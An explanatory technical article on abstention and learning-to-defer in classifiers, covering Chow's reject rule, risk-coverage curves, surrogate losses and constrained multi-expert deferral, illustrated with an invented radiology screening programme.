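# Abstention and deferral in learned decision systems under risk constraints

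## Abstaining, deferring and limiting risk

Many organisations leave some decisions to models trained on past cases. Banks use them to judge loan applications, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in scans. Such a model normally answers every case, including those on which it does little better than guessing. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) count this as a drawback in fields like medical diagnosis and engineering, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, and they survey some fifty years of attempts to let models decline to answer.

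A system can also decline to decide a case by leaving it open, falling back on a safe action, or handing it to a person. Each option prevents some of the system's errors but has drawbacks, for example delay or an hour of a specialist's time. Researchers study when a system should decline and how its operators can keep a specified loss under a limit.

### Policies and the option to decline

A policy is a rule that maps the information about a case to an action. For a model that reads scans the actions might be "disease" and "no disease". Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, who study the choice of medical treatments, add one more action and write the policy as

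$$\pi : \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1, *\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible patient records, 1 means "treat", 0 means "do not treat" and the star means that the policy assigns neither. Choosing the star is abstention.

Abstention does not specify what happens to the patient next. The clinic might repeat a test or apply a safe default, an action its doctors chose beforehand because they trust it to do little harm. In deferral, the system hands the case to a particular person or group, and the rule depends on how well they are likely to perform. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant penalty for handing over a case. Because the penalty is the same for every case, the rule does not depend on who receives the case.

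A system abstains when its answer is too likely to be wrong. People often confuse this with refusal, which depends on what the request contains. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if its answer would certainly be correct. As a model becomes more accurate, it should abstain less but refuse as often as before, so an evaluator who counts both as "declined" cannot tell an uncertain system from a strict one.

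Passing a case to a larger model is a less obvious source of confusion. Developers do this to save money, using a small model for the easy questions and a larger one for the rest. In Mao's mathematics, the larger model is another expert, with its computing bill as the cost. For counting errors, though, the arrangement differs from abstention because a machine still decides the case, so the larger model's mistakes belong in the system's own error rate. A developer can also run the larger model on every stored case to measure how often it errs, which would be expensive to do with a radiologist. From here on, deferral means handing a case to people.

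### Chow's rule

The basic rule for abstaining comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow worked it out at the Burroughs Corporation in 1957 and returned to it at IBM in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow's machine could either identify a character or reject it for special handling, such as a second scan or inspection by eye.

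The derivation needs only three costs. Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. For a case $x$, let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely answer given everything in $x$. A system that gives this answer will be wrong with probability $1 - m(x)$, so the two choices have these expected costs:

$$\text{answer: } 1 - m(x) \qquad\qquad \text{abstain: } c$$

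Abstaining has the lower expected loss when $1 - m(x) > c$, that is, when the probability of error exceeds the loss from abstaining. Chow's rule takes the action with the lower expected loss on each case. This minimizes the expected loss of the whole policy, which is the average of the expected losses over all cases.

Real costs rarely come as 0 and 1, but rescaling takes care of that. If a correct answer costs $W_c$, an abstention $W_r$ and an error $W_e$, then

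$$c = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

If a wrong reading costs a clinic 500 euros, an abstention costs 50 and a correct automatic reading costs nothing (invented figures), then $c$ is 50/500, or 0.10. This simple threshold assumes that all errors are equally bad. Chow's 1957 paper instead gives each kind of error its own weight, since reading a 4 as a 9 may do more damage than reading it as an asterisk. A screening clinic would also want separate weights, because a missed tumour and a false alarm seldom do equal harm. With these weights, the system computes the expected cost of each possible answer and abstains if all of them exceed the cost of abstaining.

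With two possible answers, the rule is to abstain when the probability of disease lies between $c$ and $1 - c$. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), $c = 0.2$, so the system answers "disease" at any probability above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A model can therefore follow Chow's rule even if some of its probabilities are inaccurate, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of both thresholds. Once $c$ reaches one half, the system never abstains, because the more probable answer is right at least half the time.

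Some managers have a quota instead of a price. For example, their staff may be able to inspect at most 5% of the characters. Chow showed that the policy with the fewest errors under such a quota has the same form, except that the permitted reject rate sets the threshold.

Medical treatments need a slightly different version, because a treatment is not right or wrong the way a label is. Sawarni and colleagues credit an abstaining policy with the average of the expected outcomes with and without treatment, plus a small bonus $p$. The better option exceeds this average by half the difference between the two outcomes, so abstaining scores higher than choosing the better option whenever that difference is below $2p$. The system abstains when the choice makes little difference or when the evidence is too weak to tell which option is better.

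Chow's proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Mao also reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a threshold on a model's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible classifier; they instead train a second function, a rejector, alongside the predictor. Both objections leave Chow's derivation intact and concern the gap between the true $m(x)$ and the model's estimate of it, which causes most of the difficulty in practice.

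### The risk-coverage curve

The example throughout is an invented screening programme in which a model reads 10,000 scans and may pass any of them to a radiologist. The scans fall into four groups of 2,500, and every scan in a group has the same chance of error.

| Group | Model's error rate | Radiologists' error rate | Model's errors if it reads the group | Radiologists' errors if they read it |
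|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 25 | 50 |
| B | 4% | 3% | 100 | 75 |
| C | 12% | 5% | 300 | 125 |
| D | 25% | 30% | 625 | 750 |

If $c$ is 0.10 and the model's estimates of its own error rates are correct, then under Chow's rule the model keeps groups A and B, where its chance of error is below 10%, and abstains on C and D.

Two numbers describe the result. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer, $\ell$ for the loss (here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise) and $g(x)$ for the decision to keep a case, which is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases:

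$$\phi = P(g(X) = 1), \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{\phi}$$

In the programme, the model keeps 5,000 of 10,000 scans, so coverage is 50%. It makes 125 errors on those scans, so selective risk is 2.5%. In conformal prediction, a neighbouring field, "coverage" instead means the chance that a set of answers contains the true one.

Moving the threshold changes both numbers. A plot of selective risk against coverage, as the threshold runs from strict to lax, is the risk-coverage curve. The programme's has four points:

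| Groups the model keeps | Coverage | Errors on kept scans | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25 | 1.0% |
| A, B | 50% | 125 | 2.5% |
| A, B, C | 75% | 425 | 5.7% |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 1,050 | 10.5% |

The error-reject curve is an older plot of the error rate against the share of rejected cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still describes it as the common way to display such a model's performance. Chow's version counts errors as a share of all cases, so at $c = 0.10$ the programme's error rate would be 1.25% (the same 125 errors divided by 10,000). Anyone comparing published figures has to check which denominator each one uses.

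Chow proved that the slope of the error-reject curve at any point is the negative of the threshold there. In the programme, abstaining on group D removes 625 errors with 2,500 abstentions, or one error for every four scans. Abstaining on C as well removes one more error for every eight scans or so. The rate falls to one error per 25 scans for B and one per 100 for A. The first abstentions remove the most errors per scan, and Chow remarked that engineers already knew from practice how much rejection it takes to remove the last few errors.

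The value of $c$ therefore limits the error probability of each scan the system keeps, while selective risk is the average over all kept scans. Here, every kept scan has an error probability of at most 10%, but the average is only a quarter of that. An operator who wants a selective risk of 10% and sets the threshold at 0.10 will abstain far more than necessary.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone, without checking any answers. As the threshold rises, the reject rate falls, and the error rate is the sum of these falls, each multiplied by the threshold at which it occurs. For the kept scans, this gives 25% × 1% + 25% × 4%, or 1.25% of all cases, as before. Chow valued this method because finding errors takes human inspection, while rejections are easy to count. But it works only if the model's probabilities are right. For an overconfident model,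 it will give a low error rate however many mistakes the model makes.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A model can be at risk of error for two quite different reasons, and a confidence threshold is suited to only one of them.

Some cases are ambiguous, as when two scans look identical though one patient is ill and the other healthy. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data does not help here, because the scans lack the information that would separate the two patients. Only another measurement can supply it, and a radiologist looking at the same scans may do no better than the model. Group D could be ambiguous in this way. More data also does not help when the model is too simple to follow the true pattern, for example when it draws a straight line but the boundary between ill and healthy is curved. A richer model may fix that problem, but it needs more data and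 computing and is more likely to fit noise.

Other cases are unfamiliar because they differ too much from anything in the training set. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes: the training data never includes every situation, a sensor breaks, someone builds an input to mislead the model, or the population drifts. If the programme buys a scanner from a new manufacturer, the model may give its images a 99% probability of "no disease" without good grounds, and Chow's rule will accept those predictions. Chow assumed that the designer knows all the classes and how their patterns vary, so in his theory ambiguity is the only reason to reject.

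A system needs the predictor's output, usually some measure of confidence, to detect ambiguous scans. It can detect unfamiliar ones with a separate filter that compares each new scan with the training set before the predictor runs. An engineer can add such a filter to any existing model, but on its own it will miss ambiguous scans that closely resemble the training data, because it has no information about where the predictor goes wrong.

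### What a limit applies to

A risk constraint requires the policy to keep some loss at or below a stated limit. "At most 6% errors" is not yet specific enough to test.

A 6% limit on selective risk can apply to the overall average or to each group separately. If it applies to the average, the model may keep A, B and C, with an average risk of 5.7%. Patients in group C then face an error rate of 12%, twice the limit, and account for 300 of the 425 errors. A 6% limit within each group would exclude C and reduce coverage from 75% to 50%. A change in the mix of scans can also break the overall limit. If group C grows to 40% of the scans and the others shrink to 20% each, selective risk on A, B and C rises to 7.25%, even though the error rate in each group is unchanged. If every kept group is below 6%, no change in the mix can push the average above 6%.

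Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this effect on language models answering multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold chosen for the overall average exceeded the risk limit in up to 47% of resampled trials. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, separate thresholds for nested groups of questions eliminated violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, one of those two models abstained on every question. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a system that answers nothing can't exceed the limit.

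The period matters too. Spread the programme's 5,000 kept scans over fifty weeks, 100 a week, and 125 errors come to 2.5 a week. But the yearly figure would be the same if the model made no errors for forty weeks and 125 in the last ten, when the rate would be 12.5%. A limit on the yearly average tolerates that and a weekly limit does not. The choice is pressing for systems that learn on the job, since they tend to make most of their mistakes early, and a limit on cumulative harm allows them to make up for a bad start. (A limit may also hold only on average or with a given probability, which is the business of the certificates discussed later.)

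The distinction with the largest consequences in this example is between the machine's errors and everyone's. Team error is the error rate over all cases, whoever decides them. If $R_H$ is the radiologists' error rate on the scans that they receive, then

$$\text{team error} = \phi R + (1 - \phi) R_H .$$

With $c = 0.10$, the radiologists receive C and D, where they err on 5% and 30% of scans, so their error rate $R_H$ is 17.5%. The machine reads the other half of the scans with an error rate of 2.5%, so the team's error rate is the average of the two, 10%. The programme's director could accurately report a 2.5% error rate for the machine even though one patient in ten received a wrong reading.

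Radiologists working alone would also have made 1,000 errors in 10,000 scans. The model makes 25 fewer errors than they would in group A and 25 more in group B, and they read groups C and D as they would have anyway. The programme halves their reading, which may be quite valuable, but it has not made the readings more accurate.

The model errs on a quarter of the scans in group D, far above the threshold, so Chow's rule defers them to the radiologists, who make 125 more errors than the model would have made. A constant cost $c$ cannot represent a radiologist who is good at group C and poor at group D. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost $c(x)$ that may differ from case to case. If that cost includes the radiologist's chance of error on each scan, the rule compares the model with the radiologist.

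## How a system learns when a person would do better

A system can learn from past cases how its accuracy compares with a person's. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training the model on the errors of the whole system, including the person's, and called this learning to defer. In one of their examples, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases itself if the doctor would miss even more of them.

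### The optimal rule

The deferral loss charges the system for whichever answer it ends up using. As before, $f(x)$ is the model's answer, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the model keeps the case and 0 if it hands the case over. Let $H$ be the person's answer and $\beta$ the cost of asking, measured in errors. The loss is

$$L = E\big[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\} + (1-g(X))\,(\mathbf{1}\{H\neq Y\}+\beta)\,\big]$$

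where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best policy by finding the cheaper action for each case. Let $m(x)$ again be the probability of the most likely answer, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the person is right. The expected costs are

$$\text{keep: } 1-m(x) \qquad\qquad \text{defer: } 1-a(x)+\beta$$

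so the system should defer when $a(x)-\beta > m(x)$. If the person were equally good at every case, this would be Chow's rule with $c = 1-a+\beta$.

A person can do better than even the best possible model if they have information it lacks. A radiologist, for example, may also have the patient's notes or earlier scans. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this, but it is hard for the system to recognise, from the scan alone, the cases in which the extra information helps.

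If the director of the hypothetical screening programme considers avoiding one error worth the time it takes to read 50 scans, the penalty for asking a person to read one scan is 1/50 of an error, or 0.02.

| Group | Model's chance of being right | Radiologists' chance, less 0.02 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.96 | keep |
| B | 0.96 | 0.95 | keep |
| C | 0.88 | 0.93 | defer |
| D | 0.75 | 0.68 | keep |

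Only group C goes to the radiologists. They are also slightly better than the model on group B, but not by enough to justify their time. The model makes 750 errors on the scans it keeps and the radiologists make 125 on theirs, so team error is 8.75%. Chow's rule with $c = 0.10$ gave a team error of 10% and took twice as much of the radiologists' time.

However, selective risk rises from 2.5% to 10% because the model now keeps group D, so a director who looked only at the model's error rate would choose the worse policy.

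### Limits on staff time and on errors

If the radiologists don't have time for all of group C and can take only 1,000 scans, every one should still come from C, the only group where deferring is worthwhile. Each deferral there prevents 0.07 errors on average, so 1,000 deferrals cut the model's 1,050 errors to 980, for a team error rate of 9.8%.

A Lagrange multiplier turns this kind of limit into a price. Here the price is an amount $k$ added to the cost of asking, so the system defers when

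$$a(x)-\beta-k > m(x).$$

The operator raises $k$ until the number of deferrals fits the staff's capacity. In the programme, deferring a scan from group C gains 0.93 − 0.88 = 0.05, so $k$ should be 0.05. The director can also use this figure to value extra capacity, since each additional reading would save 0.05 of an error after accounting for the radiologist's time.

If 300 difficult scans arrive on one morning, the last may wait for days, even if the year's total stays within the limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models backed by experts with limited capacity, where the penalty for handing over a case depends on the current state of the system. The surcharge $k$ would then rise and fall with the workload.

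A limit on selective risk works differently. Suppose a regulator requires the model to err on at most 5% of the scans it keeps. Groups A and B contain 5,000 scans with 125 errors, and the limit allows 250, which leaves 125 more. Each scan kept from group D adds 0.25 expected errors but raises the number allowed by only 0.05, so it uses up 0.20 of the remaining 125. The model can keep 625 of the 2,500 scans in group D and must defer the other 1,875.

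The radiologists are worse than the machine at those scans. Team error rises from 8.75% to about 9.7%, or 94 more wrong readings, and the radiologists' workload grows from 2,500 scans to 4,375. Patients are worse off even though the machine's record looks much better. A regulator concerned with patients would limit team error instead.

Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet. If staffing allows only 1,000 deferrals, deferring scans in group D gives the lowest selective risk, but the model still makes 800 errors on the 9,000 scans it keeps. That is an error rate of 8.9%, so no policy can meet both the staffing limit and the 5% limit.

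Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, give a general form for rules with several constraints. The possible actions are the labels and deferral. For each action $i$, let $\psi_{0,i}(x)$ be its chance of being right on case $x$, and let $\psi_{j,i}(x)$ be the amount it adds to the quantity that constraint $j$ limits. The best policy takes the action with the largest value of

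$$\psi_{0,i}(x) - \sum_j k_j\,\psi_{j,i}(x)$$

with one multiplier $k_j$ for each constraint. For a limit on staff time, $\psi_{j,i}$ is 1 for deferral and 0 for every label, which gives the surcharge above. Other constraints can limit the difference in outcomes between demographic groups.

Such a constraint has to apply to the whole system, because two fairly even-handed decision makers can form an unfair team. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on the task of classifying tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 when the system chose between them by comparing confidence.

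### Why the rule may have to randomise

At a deferral penalty of 0.05, keeping and deferring a scan in group C have the same expected loss, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which of these scans the radiologists should read. The system defers all 2,500 if the penalty is slightly lower and none if it is slightly higher. To defer 1,000 on average, it has to defer each scan in the group with probability 0.4. Under the 5% limit on selective risk, it similarly keeps each scan in group D with probability 0.25.

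Charusaie and Samadi prove that such randomisation makes the problem much easier. A deterministic rule must defer either all cases of a given kind or none of them. Choosing the best kinds to defer within a staffing limit is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. A randomised rule can defer a fraction of the cases of one kind, which turns the problem into a linear programme that computers solve easily.

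Their result extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the statistical test that detects the most true effects while keeping false alarms below a limit. That test also uses a threshold, and it chooses at random when a case falls exactly on it.

The usual way to derive a constrained rule is to find the multipliers and then minimise the combined loss. Charusaie and Samadi warn that this yields the best achievable value but may not identify a policy that achieves it. In group C, for example, deferring all of the group and deferring none of it both minimise the combined loss when the multiplier is 0.05, but the first breaks the staffing limit and the second leaves staff capacity unused.

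Most models give nearly every case a slightly different score, so few cases lie exactly on the threshold and randomisation matters little. It matters more for coarse scores, such as a risk grade from one to five. A clinic that prefers not to randomise could instead defer whichever scans on the threshold arrive first, as long as arrival time is unrelated to how hard a scan is to read.

For a single constraint, Charusaie and Samadi find the multiplier by a simple search on labelled cases held back from training. They prove that, with high probability, the violation on new cases exceeds the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of held-back cases. Errors in the estimated probabilities increase this excess. They also tested the method on income data from the American Community Survey, with a simulated expert who was right 85% of the time for one racial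 group and 60% for the other. The fitted rule met its fairness limits on the test data. Human experts may be harder to model than this simulated expert, which had only two fixed error rates.

### Training with a surrogate loss

Nobody knows $m(x)$ and $a(x)$ in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases that come with the true answer and the person's answer. Searching directly for the policy with the lowest deferral loss on those cases is difficult because neural networks learn through small changes to their weights. A small change usually alters no decision, so the loss stays the same, but occasionally a decision flips and the loss jumps. The training algorithm therefore can't use the loss to determine which way to change the weights. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, note that finding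 the exact minimum of the deferral loss is NP-hard even in simple settings.

One shortcut is to mark each training case "defer" or "keep", according to who got it right, and train an ordinary classifier on the marks. Charusaie and Samadi prove that this can fail no matter how many training cases there are, because combining whether the person was right and whether the model was right into a single mark loses information. They construct two populations that produce the same marks but need different rules. In each population, the right rule has a loss of at most one third, while the other population's rule has a loss of two thirds.

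Researchers minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors directly. Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no decision to defer with a probability of deferring, and the count of errors with a measure based on log-probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to more than two labels and tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The trained system never deferred. As the network fitted its training images, its loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the network always appeared to be the better choice.

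Their own surrogate gives the network one output for each label and one more for deferral. The softmax function turns these outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Write $q_y$ for the share of label $y$ and $q_\perp$ for the share of deferral. The loss on a training case is

$$-\log q_Y \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{H=Y\}\,\log q_\perp.$$

The term $-\log q_Y$ is the standard loss for training classifiers, and it falls as the true label's share rises. The term with $q_\perp$ falls as deferral's share rises, but it applies only to cases where the person was right. When the person was wrong, only the first term remains, so training pushes the true label's share up and, because the shares add up to 1, pushes deferral's share down.

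Averaged over all the cases that look like $x$, the true-label term gives each label a weight equal to its probability $P(Y=y \mid x)$, and the other term gives deferral a weight of $a(x)$. These weights add up to $1+a(x)$. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

$$q_y = \frac{P(Y=y\mid x)}{1+a(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)}.$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest share exactly when $a(x)$ exceeds $m(x)$. This is the optimal rule when there is no penalty for asking. For a scan in group C that the model classifies as healthy, the shares are 0.45 for "no disease", 0.06 for "disease" and 0.49 for deferral, so the system defers. In group D, they are 0.44, 0.15 and 0.41, so it uses the model's answer.

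Adding a cost for asking the person changes the weights. In Mozannar and Sontag's general version, each action's weight is the highest cost of any action on that case minus the action's own cost, so lower-cost actions get more weight.

### What consistency promises

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that the policy that minimises it also minimises the deferral loss. The proof assumes that the outputs can be any function of the case and that training reaches the true minimum over the whole population. A real model can represent only some functions and is trained on a limited number of cases.

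Suppose that patients fall into two groups and that the person diagnoses one of them perfectly. A model that can separate ill from healthy patients only with a straight line should ignore that group and fit the line to the other. But the surrogate still rewards correct predictions for every patient, so the fitted line is a compromise that may suit neither group.

Mozannar and Sontag simulated this situation 200 times with linear models and 1,000 training cases. They weighted the true-label term by $\alpha$ on cases where the expert was right. With $\alpha = 1$, the only value for which the surrogate is consistent (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022, *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*), their method only matched a simple alternative that trains the classifier without regard to the expert. With $\alpha = 0$, the model ignored the cases that the expert could handle, and accuracy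 was 6.4 percentage points higher than the alternative's (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

Realizable consistency is better suited to limited models. It requires that, if some policy the model can represent makes no errors, minimising the surrogate finds a policy that also makes none. Few real tasks allow an error-free policy. Mao reports a proof by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues that the softmax surrogate lacks realizable consistency. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses that have both realizable and Bayes consistency.

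Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, prove guarantees for particular model families and for training that stops short of the minimum. If there is one expert and the model family can reach the surrogate's lowest possible value, training to within $\epsilon$ of that value brings the deferral loss within $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the best. Because of the square root, $\epsilon$ must be very small for the guarantee to be tight. An $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 guarantees a deferral loss within about 2.8 percentage points of the best, but an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 only within about 28 points. Engineers rarely know $\epsilon$ because they do not know the minimum.

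### Scores that are not probabilities

A hospital may want to know how likely the radiologist is to be right, as well as who should read the scan. The softmax surrogate seems to provide this. Since $q_\perp = a/(1+a)$ at the minimum, the estimate of $a$ is

$$\hat a(x) = \frac{q_\perp}{1-q_\perp}.$$

For group C, 0.487/0.513 gives the correct value, 0.95. But the softmax function doesn't keep $q_\perp$ below one half. If training overshoots and $q_\perp$ reaches 0.55, the estimated chance of being right becomes 1.22, which is not a valid probability.

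Verma and Nalisnick trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. With those values rounded down to 1, the expected calibration error (the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual frequency) was still 7.58%.

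The system may still choose the right reader on such images, because that choice depends only on which output is largest. The exact values matter once the operator changes the rule after training. The operator then has to subtract a new asking cost, or a surcharge for a busy week, from $a(x)$, and subtracting 0.02 from 1.22 is meaningless because 1.22 is not a valid probability. The methods for constrained deferral above also depend on these probabilities.

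Verma and Nalisnick's fix trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the expert is right. Each outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the surrogate loss remains consistent. In the same experiment, the calibration error fell to 3.01%. The drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

Cao and colleagues traced the fault to the symmetry of the original loss, which treats deferral as one more label. The labels exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's chance of being right can be high or low whatever those probabilities are. The researchers proved that every consistent loss with this symmetry leads to unbounded estimates of the expert's accuracy, so softmax itself is not the cause. Their version keeps softmax for the labels and estimates the expert's accuracy with a separate, bounded function.

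### Training together or separately

Many hospitals already have a model they would rather not retrain. They can train a second model to estimate how likely the radiologist is to be right on each scan, then compare that with the first model's probability of being right. This rule is also consistent, and hospitals can change the penalty for asking the radiologist without retraining either model. Mao's two-stage method also starts with a fixed predictor, but trains the deferral rule with its own surrogate loss. Both methods use a predictor trained to handle every case, including those that will be deferred.

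Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with separate confidence estimates on CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They drew from these labels to simulate a typical annotator, who was right on 95.22% of images. The systems could learn from 50,000 images without human labels and 5,000 with them, and were tested on the other 5,000. Mozannar and Sontag averaged the figures over ten random splits.

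| Method | Team accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, missing expert answers filled in | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning on the real answers | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

Joint training gave the most accurate team, about one percentage point better than the annotator alone. But it referred 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with 21% for the separate estimates, and the comparison included no penalty for referrals. If the referral rates stayed the same, the separate estimates would have the lower total loss, counting both errors and penalties, once the penalty per referral exceeded about 0.043 of an error. At the programme's penalty of 0.02, joint training would still have the lower total loss.

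The amount of training data also matters. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, with only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.12% and separate estimates 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap partly to the fact that separate estimates require training two networks instead of one. On the hate-speech task with one of the simulated experts, the two approaches were close, at 92.91% and 92.42%. Joint training seems most useful when data are scarce or the model is too small to learn the whole task. For a large model with plenty of data, the convenience of adding a rule after training may outweigh the benefit of joint training.

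### Several experts

When several people are available, the system subtracts each person's fee from their chance of being right on a case, then compares the highest result with the model's score. Suppose the programme can also call on a specialist who errs on 10% of group D, does no better than the other radiologists elsewhere, and charges 0.05 per scan. The specialist's score on group D is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the model, so the system sends those scans to the specialist, and team error drops from 8.75% to 5%.

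This rule is harder to learn than to state. The obvious extension of the softmax surrogate adds one output for each expert and rewards every expert who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives too much weight to cases that many experts get right. If six of eight experts were right on a training case, it gets seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Experts tend to agree on easy cases, so training concentrates on those and neglects the difficult ones, where it matters most who decides.

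Adding copies of the same expert also makes the shares harder to tell apart, so the best decision becomes much harder to learn even though it hasn't changed. In group C, the shares for deferral and for the model's answer differ by 0.036 with one radiologist. Adding seven equally good radiologists raises the common denominator from 1.95 to 8.6 and shrinks the difference to 0.008.

An earlier fix rewards only one correct expert per case, the one with the highest current score. This removes the extra weight, but it lowers the scores of the other experts who were also right. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score by chance keeps getting the reward, which widens the gap. A specialist who is valuable on a small share of cases may never get a high enough score to be assigned those cases.

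Montreuil and colleagues instead use softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. Each expert's estimate then depends only on that expert's record, not on whether the other experts agree. They tested this method against five earlier surrogates on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10H and Covertype, a forest-cover dataset. They report that theirs was the only method that remained stable as they added experts, and the only one that beat a classifier working alone on all three real datasets. A poor surrogate can therefore make a team perform worse than if the system never deferred.

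All these methods assume that each expert's ability stays the same, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points to radiologists whose performance fell over a single morning.

### When expert answers are missing

Standard training needs every expert's answer on every training case. With 50,000 scans and three radiologists, that means 150,000 readings. Few clinics would pay for that many readings, most of them on scans that the system will never defer.

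The surrogate requires only a record of whether the expert was right, so gaps in the expert data are easier to fill. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on the 5,000 images with human labels to predict when the annotator would err. They used its predictions for the other 50,000 images and trained the system on both sets. This gave the best result in the table above, but the annotator there was a simulated average of many people. An individual radiologist with unusual weaknesses would be harder to predict from a small sample. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, since human errors follow some common patterns. Pooling provides more data, but it hides the differences between individuals, which a system with several experts needs.

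The system can also choose which answers to request. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), an algorithm decides during training when an expert's answer is worth requesting. On ten public datasets, it used fewer expert answers than the standard method and was about as accurate. The experts were simulated, and each was accurate on certain classes, which probably makes their strengths easier to learn from a few answers.

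If answers are missing at random, the engineer can weight the available ones more heavily. When each scan has a one-in-four chance of getting a reading, each reading counts four times. The estimates are then right on average but noisy. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, calculate this noise for a related problem, in which the system may buy extra information for an expert and the training records contain only some of that information. Suppose an expert with this information never errs, the fees come to 0.05, and each of 1,000 records has a one-in-four chance of including the information. With their weighting and a cost ceiling of 1.06, variation in the number of complete records alone gives the estimated cost a standard deviation of about 0.055, which is larger than the fees.

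Their remedy uses an expert whose unaided answer is available for every record, so every record contributes to training. The system learns how often that expert errs, then how often each other option errs when the expert is right and when the expert is wrong. In their experiments on retrieving evidence for claims and on buying sensitive personal data, this approach usually beat training on complete records that cost the same in total.

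Reweighting assumes that the chance of getting an answer is known and does not depend on whether the answer would be right. Hospital records often violate this. If colleagues pass the specialist only the scans that puzzled them, the specialist's record will look worse than it should. A system trained on that record would defer to the specialist too rarely, and more records of the same kind would not fix the problem. A hospital can avoid this by having the specialist read a random sample of all scans for a few weeks.

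### Unfamiliar cases

The rule compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the radiologist's accuracy, and the system learns both from the same training cases. Both may therefore be unreliable on images from a new type of scanner. The radiologist may read the new images well, but the training cases contain no evidence of this. Better calibration on familiar scans does not help, because it shows only how reliable the estimates are on those scans.

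Charusaie and Samadi's framework can force the system to defer such cases. The constraint limits the share of unfamiliar cases that the model keeps. Its effect is to subtract a penalty from the score of every label, leaving the score of deferral unchanged. The penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is how common such a case is among the unfamiliar ones and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ how common it is in the training population. If an image is a hundred times as common among the new scanner's images as in the training data, the penalty can outweigh a confidence of 99%.

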